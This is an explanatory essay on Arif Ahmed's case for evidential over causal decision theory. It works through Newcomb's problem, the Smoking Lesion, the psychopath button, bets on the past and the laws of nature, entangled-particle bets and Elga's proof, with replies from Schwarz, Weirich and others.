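# Arif Ahmed's Evidence, Decision and Causality and the case for evidential decision theory

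## The dispute with causal decision theory and the everyday cases

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and what she wants. Most decision theorists accept some form of the rule that she should multiply the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, add up the products, and choose an option with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of an outcome conditional on the choice, so an option scores well if choosing it would be good news. Causal decision theorists count only what the choice might bring about, and hold fixed the agent's opinions about everything she cannot affect. The causal view prevails among philosophers who draw the distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

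The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends the evidential view in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He later edited a volume of essays, *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), and wrote a short introduction, *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021). In the introduction, he summarizes the view: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that divides the two camps, and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if he guessed that she would take only that box. She knows all this, but not what he guessed.

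Suppose she trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time, whichever way she chooses, and values money in proportion to its amount. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives an option A the value

V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A & S)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S. Cr(S | A) is her credence, or degree of confidence from 0 to 1, in S on the assumption that she chooses A, and u(A & S) is what it is worth to her to choose A when S holds. One-boxing comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing comes to 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So the evidentialist leaves the thousand behind, and it isn't close. The predictor could in fact be much worse at his job. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value as soon as his reliability passes 50.05%.

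Causal decision theory (CDT) comes in several versions. Ahmed's main target is the one David Lewis published in 1981, in which the states are "dependency hypotheses". Each is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Writing K for such a hypothesis, the value of an option is

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K)

and the credence no longer varies with the option. In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter: either the million is in the box whatever she does, or it is absent whatever she does. If p is her credence that it is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is the same sum plus $1,000. The size of p makes no difference to the gap.

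Robert Stalnaker, and later Allan Gibbard and William Harper, got the same result from counterfactuals, statements about what would be true if something were different. They weighted each state by the agent's credence that it would obtain if she chose A. Taking one box would not change a guess the predictor made yesterday, so her credence that she would find a million if she took one box is her credence that the million is there.

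The causalist's arithmetic rests on dominance reasoning, which favors two-boxing because it pays more whether or not the million is there. But everyone agrees that such reasoning can go wrong. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, and conclude that she should not study, even though students who study are more likely to pass. Causalists explain the mistake by saying that passing depends causally on studying, and that dominance applies only where the states are causally independent of the options. According to Weirich's (2015) review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed instead holds that dominance applies only where the states are *evidentially* independent of the options. Both restrictions rule out the student's reasoning, but they give different results in Newcomb's problem. The predictor's guess does not depend causally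 on the agent's choice, but the choice is excellent evidence of the guess, so dominance applies under the causalist's restriction and not under Ahmed's. Weirich, himself a causalist, concedes that an appeal to dominance is therefore not a decisive argument for two-boxing, since the two sides disagree about what the principle is.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives two more causalist arguments. The first, from Nozick, is that a friend who had looked inside the opaque box and wished you well would advise you to take both boxes, whatever she had seen. The second, from Brian Skyrms, is that an evidentialist would pay the predictor not to show her what is in the box. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes whether or not the million was there, and the prospect of her doing so is evidence that the opaque box is empty. On the figures above, she would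 pay $100,000 to stay ignorant, because she would then expect $890,000 rather than $11,000. Evidentialists reply that people who one-box win more on average. Schwarz sees no consensus coming after more than fifty years of debate.

### What causal beliefs are good for

Ahmed opens his preface with "Causality is a pointless superstition", then says the book is about the "pointless" part. He assumes that causal relations exist and asks whether beliefs about them play a special role in decisions. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses only the agent's credences and values, while causal decision theory (CDT) also uses her beliefs about what depends causally on what. If those extra beliefs never lead to better advice, a decision theorist can drop them, so the causalist needs at least one case in which CDT gives the right advice and EDT the wrong advice. Newcomb's problem can't easily be that case,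 because people disagree about what to choose in it. Ahmed therefore works through the other candidates, and later adds cases of his own in which he thinks the causalist chooses badly, including a bet on the state of the distant past.

EDT looks simpler than CDT in the framework Ahmed uses, which is due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker and takes preference between pieces of news as basic. There, EDT can be stated in one line: choose an option that you like at least as much as any other. CDT takes more work because the causalist needs credences in extremely fine-grained hypotheses about the chance of each outcome given each option. Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that this difference is partly due to the starting point. If one starts instead, as James Joyce did in 1999, with a preference relation that ranks propositions by how good it would be if they were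 true, CDT can be stated in one line and the evidentialist has to find the probabilities of very fine-grained propositions. Schwarz calls it a tie. He also doubts that CDT commits anyone to a metaphysics of causation, since it can be stated in terms of what would happen if one chose a given option.

Still, Schwarz grants that EDT is conceptually simpler and that this counts in its favour. That seems about right. Simplicity would favour EDT if the two theories handled the cases equally well, but it would hardly excuse bad advice in a clear case.

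### Smoking Lesion and the tickle defence

For a long time, causalists used a medical example as their clear case. When the link between smoking and lung cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that the two had a common cause, a genetic condition that produces a desire to smoke and, by a separate route, cancer. Philosophers borrowed the story and called it Smoking Lesion. In their version, an agent who believes the story must decide whether to smoke. She mildly prefers smoking to not smoking and very much wants not to have cancer.

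In Schwarz's textbook, the agent values smoking without cancer at 1, abstaining without cancer at 0, smoking with cancer at −9 and abstaining with cancer at −10. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−9) = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so it seems an evidentialist must abstain. Nearly everyone thinks this is bad advice. She believes that abstaining does nothing for her health, so she would give up a small pleasure only to avoid a piece of bad news.

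Ahmed endorses the usual evidentialist answer, the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The lesion presumably gets people to smoke by making them want to, and the agent can tell whether she wants to. If she notices a craving (the "tickle"), she already has evidence that she will get cancer, and smoking adds none. If she notices no craving, she has evidence that she won't, and smoking doesn't weaken it. So her credence q that she will get cancer, given what she has noticed, is the same whether she smokes or abstains. Smoking is worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−9) = 1 − 10q and abstaining is worth −10q, so the evidentialist smokes, just as the causalist does.

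Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, states the central step formally. Let T be a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause and A the act. If C can influence A only through T, then P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C). An agent who is certain of T can drop it from both sides, which leaves P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A), and the act is no evidence of the cause.

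Unlike Ahmed, Eells also applied this argument to Newcomb's problem, and concluded that an evidentialist should take both boxes. Ahmed would take only one, so he must hold that the argument fails there. He can hold this because, as Simon Huttegger observes (according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does.

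The defence in Smoking Lesion requires the lesion to work only through the agent's desires. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which it also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Ahmed answers that the agent is then really choosing between not smoking and *trying* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the lesion. Schwarz accepts this in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*.

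Schwarz objects to the assumption that the agent knows her own desires. Ahmed suggests, following Paul Horwich, that someone ignorant of her credences and values could not apply a decision theory at all. Schwarz thinks this is confused, because a theory of rational choice requires an agent to pick the act that is in fact best by her beliefs and desires, and she can do that even if she can't report them. Ahmed also suggests that deliberation would reveal the hidden desire, because in deciding to smoke she would become confident that she will. Schwarz replies that if she is already certain that she will smoke, she has made up her mind and the value of abstaining is undefined, and that if she is less than certain, smoking is still bad news.

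Ahmed has a further argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose that EDT favours abstaining, and that the agent knows both that smoking is the worse news and that, if she abstains, it will be for that reason. Then abstaining would show her only that she responds to bad news as evidentialists do. It would give her no evidence about whether she has the lesion, so smoking wouldn't be worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

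To test this, Schwarz adds details to the story. The lesion now causes a desire to smoke so strong that everyone who has it prefers smoking with cancer to abstaining without it, and so they all smoke. People without the lesion have at most a weak desire. The agent lacks the lesion but doesn't know that, and she can't tell by introspection how strong her desire is. If she abstains, she can be highly confident that she is healthy. The evidentialist therefore abstains and the causalist smokes. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply here, because an agent who doesn't know what she wants doesn't know whether smoking is bad news for her.

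Ahmed might answer that nobody is like this. Schwarz points to the many popular psychological theories on which people act from desires they are unaware of, and adds that any coherent case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice is a problem for it, realistic or not. Ahmed can't easily insist on realism, since some of his own cases against CDT are outlandish. He could more reasonably question whether the advice is *clearly* bad. The near-unanimous verdict on Smoking Lesion was about a person who, on any natural reading, knows whether she wants a cigarette. It is less obvious what to tell someone who can't detect an overwhelming craving in herself, and Schwarz isn't fully convinced that his version is coherent. His version leaves some doubt about EDT, but the original case no longer looks like the refutation causalists thought it was.

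Howard Sobel objected that even where the tickle defence gives the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reason. This objection matters if one already thinks that reasons for action are causal, but it matters less to Ahmed's argument because he compares the theories by what they recommend.

### Prisoners' Dilemmas

Ahmed also considers economic and psychological examples and, according to Schwarz, concludes that the theories agree in nearly all of them. The only realistic Newcomb problems he accepts are Prisoners' Dilemmas between similar players, a possibility Lewis pointed out in 1979.

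Two prisoners in separate cells must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Whatever her partner does, a prisoner serves less time by confessing. But suppose she is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice. Her expected sentence is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if she confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent. An evidentialist would therefore stay silent, while a causalist would confess. The partner has the same role as the predictor. The partner's choice matters a great deal to the prisoner, who can't affect it, but her own choice is good evidence of it.

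Elections may work the same way. Spencer's review of *Newcomb's Problem* lists them, along with monetary policy, among the places where realistic cases might arise. Schwarz's textbook describes a voter who values her candidate's victory at 100, defeat at −100 and the bother of voting at −1, and thinks the chance that a single vote will decide the result is about one in ten thousand. Her vote then gains her at most 0.02 in expectation, which is less than the bother of voting, so a causalist stays at home. An evidentialist probably votes if she thinks that one or two per cent of her candidate's supporters will reason as she does and reach the same decision.

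Ahmed thinks neither answer to the Prisoners' Dilemma is obviously wrong. Schwarz agrees, but he thinks Ahmed's list of realistic cases is too short. He points out that Newcomb's problem requires only that the agent *believe* someone has predicted her choice, and he describes an experiment that might induce this belief. You have taken a pill that blocks new memories for a few minutes. The experimenter shows you $10 in a transparent box and an opaque box that holds $1,000 or nothing. The money you take will go to your favourite charity. He tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, also on the pill, and that he filled the opaque box only if you took it alone. Schwarz guesses that many people, after watching the experimenter get it right with others, would be more than 80% confident that he was telling the truth. With those sums, an evidentialist takes only the opaque box once her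 confidence that its contents match her choice passes 50.5%.

Such an experiment would make Newcomb's problem more real, but it would not make the answer any clearer. Horwich had already argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute, and Ahmed's survey supports that claim. Causalists have not produced an everyday case in which EDT plainly fails, and Ahmed's strategy needs nothing more at this stage. But the everyday cases don't count against CDT either.

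### The psychopath button

A case that Andy Egan published in 2007 seems to do that. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, unless she is one. She is confident that she isn't, but also that only a psychopath would press the button. In the version Schwarz gives in *CDT for reflective agents*, pressing is worth 10 if she is not a psychopath and −90 if she is, and doing nothing is worth 0. If her credence that she is a psychopath is 5% and we hold that fixed, as causalists do, pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5, so she should press, although this seems suicidal to most people.

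Ahmed has argued for years against Egan's counterexample to CDT, though it would seem to help his case. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he held that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, then Egan's don't either. In *Push the Button* (2012), which he reworked for the book, he argued from the transitivity of preference, the principle that an agent who would choose A over B, and B over C, should choose A over C.

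Button A is the button in Egan's case. Button B also kills all psychopaths and costs a small fee, say 1 unit, but pressing it is not evidence that the agent is a psychopath. The table gives the value of each option under the two theories, assuming that her credence that she is a psychopath, given that she presses A, is 95%.

| Option | If she is a psychopath | If she is not | Causal value | Evidential value |
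|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 | 5 | −85 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she can either press B or do nothing, everyone agrees that she should press B. If she can press either A or B, a causalist says she should press A, which has the same effects and saves the fee. By transitivity, she must then press A when the alternative is to do nothing, which is the choice in Egan's case. Anyone who accepts the causalist's choice of A over B but follows intuition and prefers doing nothing to pressing A has circular preferences. Ahmed finds that untenable and concludes that CDT survives the example, despite the intuition against it.

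Evidentialists avoid the circle because they never prefer A to B. Pressing A is dreadful news, as two-boxing is, and avoiding it is worth paying the small fee. The choice between A and B is a Newcomb problem, so Ahmed can say that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument against CDT already exists.

Weirich replies that a causalist need not press. Her theory may distinguish how she evaluates an option from how she ought to choose, and let the choice take account of what taking an option would indicate about its effects. The grounds of her preferences can then change with the available options. Weirich argues that the causalist's preferences must be transitive only while those grounds stay the same, so she may prefer A to B, B to nothing, and nothing to A.

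Schwarz shows how the grounds might shift between the two problems, since the value of pressing A depends on the other option. If the only options are A and B, the causalist expects to press A, becomes confident that she is a psychopath, and so expects −90 from pressing it. If the options are A and doing nothing, the more she leans towards pressing, the worse pressing looks, and vice versa. She settles at a 10% inclination to press and 10% confidence that she is a psychopath, where pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, the same as doing nothing.

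Ahmed objects that an agent who is 90% sure she won't press, while indifferent between pressing and not pressing, seems to have given up her agency. Schwarz compares her to an ass between two equally good stacks of hay, which can decide on one and be confident of eating it while still indifferent. The comparison is imperfect because the ass has made up its mind and she hasn't, and Schwarz allows that something below the level of her reasons may have to pick for her. Weirich's reply has its own difficulty. In his 2021 book, Ahmed reads transitivity behaviourally, as a principle about what a person would choose from different pairs of options. On that reading, a causalist who refuses to press has to deny that the principle holds for every rational agent.

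## Bets on the distant past, the laws of nature and entangled particles

Ahmed thinks CDT survives Egan's example, but he thinks other cases refute it. The simplest is a bet on the state of the world millions of years ago. He circulated this case in 2010 as *Causal Decision Theory is false* and published it in 2014, in the book and in an article, *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*.

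### Betting on the Past

Alice must choose between two bets on a proposition P, with these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Roughly, P is true if the past was bound to make Alice take Bet 2. Alice accepts soft determinism, so she thinks that the past and the laws of nature determine which bet she will take, but that she still chooses freely.

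Ahmed then makes P more precise. Alice takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P becomes the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. "Determines" means that she lowers it in every possible world with that past state and those laws. This makes P a proposition about the remote past alone, so it would still be true in a possible world with the same remote past but different laws, even if Alice raised her hand there.

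Nothing Alice does now can affect the world of ten million years ago, so a causalist holds her credence in P fixed at some value p. Bet 1 is then worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, because it pays $9 more in each column of the table.

But Alice can work out in advance how each bet will end. If she takes Bet 1, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. The same is true for anyone offered the bets, so a bookmaker who kept offering the choice could take any amount of money from a causalist. EDT uses the probability of P conditional on each choice, so it values the bets at −$1 and $1 and recommends Bet 2.

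Ahmed also redescribes Bet 1 as a bet against the laws of nature. Suppose Alice is going to take Bet 2, so that P is true. A causalist asks what would happen if she took Bet 1 instead, with the same remote past. She would win $10, but a law would have to fail, because the past and the laws together exclude her taking Bet 1. The $10 loss on Bet 2 would also require a law to fail. So in all the situations a causalist considers, Bet 1 loses $1 if the laws hold and wins $10 if they fail, while Bet 2 wins $1 if they hold and loses $10 if they fail. Taking Bet 1 is therefore betting $1 at ten to one that the laws will fail, and Alice is certain that they won't.

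### Ahmed's replies to objections

Alice knows that she will neither win nor lose $10, because two of the four outcomes in the table can't happen. If a causalist could ignore those outcomes, CDT would seem to recommend Bet 2, which would gain her $1, over Bet 1, which would lose her $1. Ahmed argues that a causalist isn't entitled to ignore them. Before she decides, Alice has some credence in P, because she may yet take Bet 2. Under CDT, she must use that same credence when she evaluates Bet 1, so the $10 prize gets some weight. If she drops an outcome because it can't accompany her choice, she is treating the choice as evidence about the past, as evidentialists do.

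Another way out is to say that Alice does affect the past. According to Peter Menzies and Huw Price's agency theory of causation, causes are whatever an agent can use to control other things. B depends causally on A if the correlation between them persists when a free agent controls A directly. The correlation between Alice's choice and the remote past persists in this case, so her choice would count as a cause of that past and CDT would recommend Bet 2. Ahmed thinks a theory with this consequence is no longer about causation, since under determinism it would make every human act a cause of all the past events that determined it. He admits that it is dogmatic to rule on how broadly the word "causation" can be used, and says that anyone who accepts the consequence can take his argument to show that if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

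The comparison with Newcomb's problem is harder to dismiss. Weirich replies on the causalist's behalf that taking Bet 1 is a sign that Alice will lose $1, but that in that situation she would lose even more by taking Bet 2. Causalists defend two-boxing in the same way when the predictor never errs. A two-boxer gets only $1,000, but she would have got nothing by taking one box. If this defense works for two-boxing, it should also work for Bet 1.

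Ahmed gives two reasons why his case adds something to Newcomb's problem. First, many reflective people favor taking two boxes even against an unerring predictor, but everyone he asked about the bets, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. Second, a supernatural predictor is easy to dismiss as fantasy, since only what Richard Jeffrey called a "space cadet" would believe in one. Plenty of sensible people are soft determinists, however, and a decision theory ought to give them good advice.

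A causalist might still object to the assumption of soft determinism, since perhaps the past does not settle Alice's choice, or she isn't free if it does. Ahmed responds with a version in which the laws give only probabilities. Let Q be a proposition about the remote past, and suppose that, given the laws, Alice should be 20% confident of Q if she takes Bet 1 and 80% confident if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Bet 1 pays $2 more either way, so a causalist takes it. But its evidential value is 0.2 × $3 + 0.8 × (−$1) = −$0.20, while that of Bet 2 is 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × (−$3) = $0.20. The theories disagree in the same way if any sum between $1 and $4 replaces the $3 in both bets.

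The causalist could insist that people living under such laws don't choose freely either. She would then have to treat any evidence for those laws as evidence that CDT doesn't apply to us. Ahmed thinks decision theory should apply to the decisions people actually face, whether or not those decisions are free in so demanding a sense.

The probabilistic version is less persuasive than the original, though. Bet 1 no longer guarantees a loss, and some people who take it win $3. The choice is now much like a Newcomb problem with a predictor who is right 80% of the time, and people disagree about what to do in those problems. So a reader might take Bet 2 when determinism makes the result certain and Bet 1 when the result is only likely.

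Ahmed attacks a compromise of this sort in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*. He argues that it is irrational to think the predictor's infallibility makes a difference, and that this view, which many people find attractive, reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. Someone who holds it might take one box only if the predictor is certain to be right. With the usual prizes and an infallible predictor, one-boxing has an evidential value of $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. A one-in-a-million chance of error changes these to $999,999 and $1,001, and it would be strange if so small a change reversed the decision.

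If Ahmed is right about this, Betting on the Past and Newcomb's problem must be decided the same way. But a convinced two-boxer can then reason from Newcomb's problem to Betting on the Past and take Bet 1. The case helps Ahmed only if the preference for Bet 2 is firmer than the preference for two boxes, so it matters a lot what his respondents in the seminars and pubs were reacting to.

### What exactly is Alice betting on?

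In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz suspects that the intuition comes from how Ahmed describes the case. In the rough version, P is the proposition that the past causes Alice to take Bet 2. P can't be true unless she takes Bet 2, so she can make it false by taking Bet 1. P is then within her control, and CDT also recommends Bet 2.

The exact version in Ahmed's article mentions the laws that *actually* hold, and Schwarz thinks this reintroduces the problem. He compares a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. On one reading, the proposition is trivially true whichever world is actual, so a bet on it can't lose. On the other, it describes our world in every detail, and would have been false if anything had been different. Suppose that a successful bet on the proposition wins $1 and a successful bet against it wins $10. Someone about to bet on it might reason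 that if she bet against it, something would be different from how it actually is, and she would win the $10. CDT then seems to tell her to bet against a logical truth, but only because her reasoning switches from the first reading to the second.

Alice's bet has the same ambiguity. If we read P so that its truth varies with her choice, Bet 2 looks like a sure win and CDT recommends it. The book avoids the word "actual" by stating P in terms of a particular system of laws, though Schwarz thinks readers can easily confuse even this version with the rough one.

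He also asks how anyone would settle the bet, since nobody can inspect the world of ten million years ago. Ahmed suggests that the bookmaker could watch Alice's hand and infer whether P is true. But then her winnings depend on what she does with her hand, which she controls, so a causalist again takes Bet 2. Ahmed raises this problem himself, late in the discussion, and suggests replacing the bet with a case in which the agent simply cares about the past.

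In Schwarz's version of that story, an agent strongly wants the state of the world 10,000 years ago to have been one that, given a certain system of laws, entails that she will lower her hand. She also likes raising her hand. To Schwarz this looks just like Newcomb's problem. The past state amounts to a prediction of what she will do, and a prediction that she will lower her hand would be good news, but she has no control over it. He leans towards saying that she should raise her hand, since she can at least enjoy that, though he has no strong intuition.

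I think this criticism largely succeeds.

Ahmed's respondents heard about a bet with cash winnings. Someone who pictures a bookmaker paying out will naturally prefer Bet 2, and a causalist who pictures this can prefer it too. Without the bookmaker and the ambiguous wording, Betting on the Past is probably about as divisive as Newcomb's problem, and so adds little to the case against CDT.

### Betting on the Laws

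Schwarz thinks a companion case from Ahmed's 2013 article *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* poses the real challenge. Alice has strong evidence for L, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. She must either affirm L or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true. Surely she should affirm it. Whether CDT implies this depends on what would have been true if she had chosen differently.

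David Lewis gave the standard account of such counterfactuals. To find out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which she does. These match our world exactly until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, a minor violation of our laws just enough to produce the act, and afterwards events follow our laws again. In Ahmed's example, Nixon doesn't press the button on his washing machine. In the closest worlds where he does, history is the same until a moment before, when a neuron fires in his brain that did not fire in ours. He presses the button and the machine runs as usual, so if he had pressed it, his clothes would have been ready an hour later.

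The account works well for the laundry example, but it has problems when the agent's statement is about the laws themselves. Suppose Alice has credence 0.9 in L, is equally likely to affirm or deny L whether or not it is true, and values a true statement at 1 and a false one at 0.

| Situation | Credence | Value if she affirmed L | Value if she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will affirm it | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
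| L is true and she will deny it | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In the first row, Alice affirms L and is right. If she had denied it, a small miracle would have violated L, so her denial would also have been true. In the second row, her denial is false, but if she had affirmed L, a miracle would have made her affirmation false too. The third row covers the case where L would be false whatever she did. On this account, CDT therefore recommends denying L.

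The margin of 0.10 is Alice's credence that L is false, and it doesn't depend on how likely she is to affirm L. Even with a credence of 0.999 in L, she should still deny it under CDT, by a margin of 0.001. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) write in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that, under CDT, you should deny Newtonian physics however confident of it you are. Under EDT, with Alice's original credence of 0.9 in L, affirming has a value of 0.9 and denying has a value of 0.1.

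In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines a colleague asking the causalist why she denied a theory she believes. She would have to answer that she does believe it, but that, since she was denying it, it would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she had no way of speaking the truth. This answer would probably not satisfy the colleague. Schwarz thinks the calculation wrongly puts the laws of nature under Alice's control. CDT was supposed to hold fixed whatever the agent can't affect, so Ahmed says that it violates the principles that motivated it. He argues that the only modification that would save CDT entails that free choice is incompatible with determinism.

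Under determinism, the past and the laws together settle what Alice does, so causalists must let one of them vary for her to consider doing anything else. Lewis's account lets the laws vary. Williamson and Sandgren blame that account, not CDT itself, for the bad advice.

### Entangled particles

Ahmed's third case uses an experiment that physicists can perform. A source sends each of two entangled particles to a separate receiver. Each receiver has a switch with three settings and displays "yes" or "no". The readings always match when the switches are on the same setting, but only 25% of the time when the settings differ.

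These figures are surprising. Suppose the particles carried instructions specifying a reading for each setting. With three settings and only two possible readings, at least one of the three pairs of different settings would share a reading. If the experimenters chose among the pairs at random, the readings should match at least a third of the time. The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that no local causal mechanism can produce correlations like these.

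Alice now chooses two different settings for the switches and bets on whether the readings match. A winning bet that they match pays $2, and a winning bet that they differ pays $1. An evidentialist values the first bet at 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and the second at 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so she bets that they differ.

In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) argue that some causalists must be willing to bet on a match. Suppose a causalist believes that the particles carry instructions she can't affect. Let a, b and c be her credences, from highest to lowest, that the instructions produce a match on each of the three pairs of settings. At least one pair must match, so a + b + c is at least 1. Her best bet on a match is worth 2a. Her best bet on different readings is worth 1 − c, which is at most a + b and therefore at most 2a. So CDT permits her to bet on a match, although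 people who do so win a third less on average than people who bet on different readings.

Of the eight hypotheses about the experiment that Ahmed and Caulton distinguish, three make trouble for CDT. All three accept a correlation without any causal connection behind it:

- The particles carry instructions, which correlate with the settings that the experimenter will choose.
- There are no prior instructions, and the two readings correlate directly with each other.
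- The reading on one receiver correlates with the setting of the other.

For the last two hypotheses, Ahmed and Caulton argue that a causalist must treat the readings as independent, because neither affects the other. If the chances of "yes" on the two receivers are x and y, the chance of a match is then xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). When the settings are equal, this chance must be 1, so x and y must be both 0 or both 1. The chances then work just like instructions, and the same argument applies. If the causalist instead gives a match on equal settings a chance below 1, she will refuse, at some price under $1, a bet that pays $1 for a match and never loses.

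By adjusting the stakes, Ahmed and Caulton extend the argument to anyone with even slight credence in one of the three hypotheses. They concede that the conflict does not arise on any version of the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible reading occurs in some branch of the world. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, had already argued that CDT can recommend betting against quantum mechanics. Ahmed and Caulton reject that argument because it treats the choices of two experimenters as the agent's own acts, when each experimenter should regard the other's choice as part of the state of the world.

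Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse*, replies that a causalist can use the chances that quantum mechanics provides. If she put the switches on different settings, the chance of a match would be one quarter, so she should bet on different readings. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, agree. They point out that the readings are not independent of each other under the second hypothesis, and that a reading is not independent of the distant setting under the third. Ahmed and Caulton's argument requires a causalist who accepts either hypothesis to assume the independence that it rules out.

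Ahmed and Caulton had anticipated part of this. They say the chances relevant to CDT measure causal influence on a single run, and may vary from run to run without matching long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that even if the chances vary, their average obeys Bell's limits if the chances on every run do, provided that the settings are independent of whatever varies.

That answer seems right for the second and third hypotheses, but the first gives up the proviso. If the instructions vary with the settings that Alice will choose, they can reproduce all the statistics of this experiment. Koberinski and colleagues object that the Bell–Kochen–Specker theorem excludes the kind of instructions that Ahmed and Caulton describe, but it doesn't exclude instructions that vary in this way. If they do vary, Alice's choice of settings is evidence about something she can't affect, and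 she does face a Newcomb problem. But to face one, she has to believe that particles match her future choices without any causal connection, which is not obviously easier to believe than that someone has predicted those choices.

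## Causal decision theories rebuilt to meet the deterministic cases

Ahmed's cases about the past and the laws were aimed at particular versions of CDT, which left open whether a better version could handle them. Elga (2021), who is a causalist, proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no theory in a very large family can do so.

### Elga's proof

These "suppositional" theories calculate the value of an option A by averaging the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent takes A. EDT conditions on A, while Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT uses counterfactuals. Elga allows any method of supposing A that yields a set of probabilities in which A is certain, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

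The proof needs two cases. In both, the agent can raise her hand or keep it down, and she is more than 50% confident of D, the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature without exceptions.

"Betting on the laws" is a slightly modified version of Ahmed's case in which the agent endorses D by raising her hand and denies D by keeping it down. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her.

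In "Newcomb on the past", the agent cares about a proposition H, which concerns only the state of the world at the first moment of 1900. H is true if that state, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand. The truth of H is worth a large amount M to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a small amount T. She can't affect the world of 1900, so the causalist argument for two-boxing applies. Whether or not H is true, she does better by T if she keeps her hand down.

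A causalist will probably want her to raise her hand in the first case and keep it down in the second. To show that no suppositional theory can recommend both, Elga assigns letters to the probabilities on each supposition:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, while D without H entails that she doesn't. Each row adds up to 1.

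In the first case, raising her hand is worth a, the probability that D is true on that supposition. Keeping it down is worth d + f, the probability that D is false. So the first verdict requires

d + f < a.

In the second case, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. The second verdict therefore requires a + b − d to be less than T/M. A causalist two-boxes however small T is compared with M, so a + b − d can't be greater than zero, which means that

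a ≤ d − b.

Together, the two requirements imply that d + f is less than d − b, so f + b must be less than zero. But f and b are probabilities, so their sum can't be negative.

The conflict comes from which credence the agent holds fixed. Suppose she is 90% confident of D and holds that credence fixed, so that a and e are both 0.9. She endorses D, as she should. But H is then at least 90% likely if she raises her hand and at most 10% likely if she doesn't. With M at 1,000,000 and T at 1,000, raising her hand is worth at least 900,000 and keeping it down at most 101,000, so she one-boxes. If she instead holds her credence in H fixed, d equals a + b and she two-boxes, but denying D is then worth b + f more than endorsing it.

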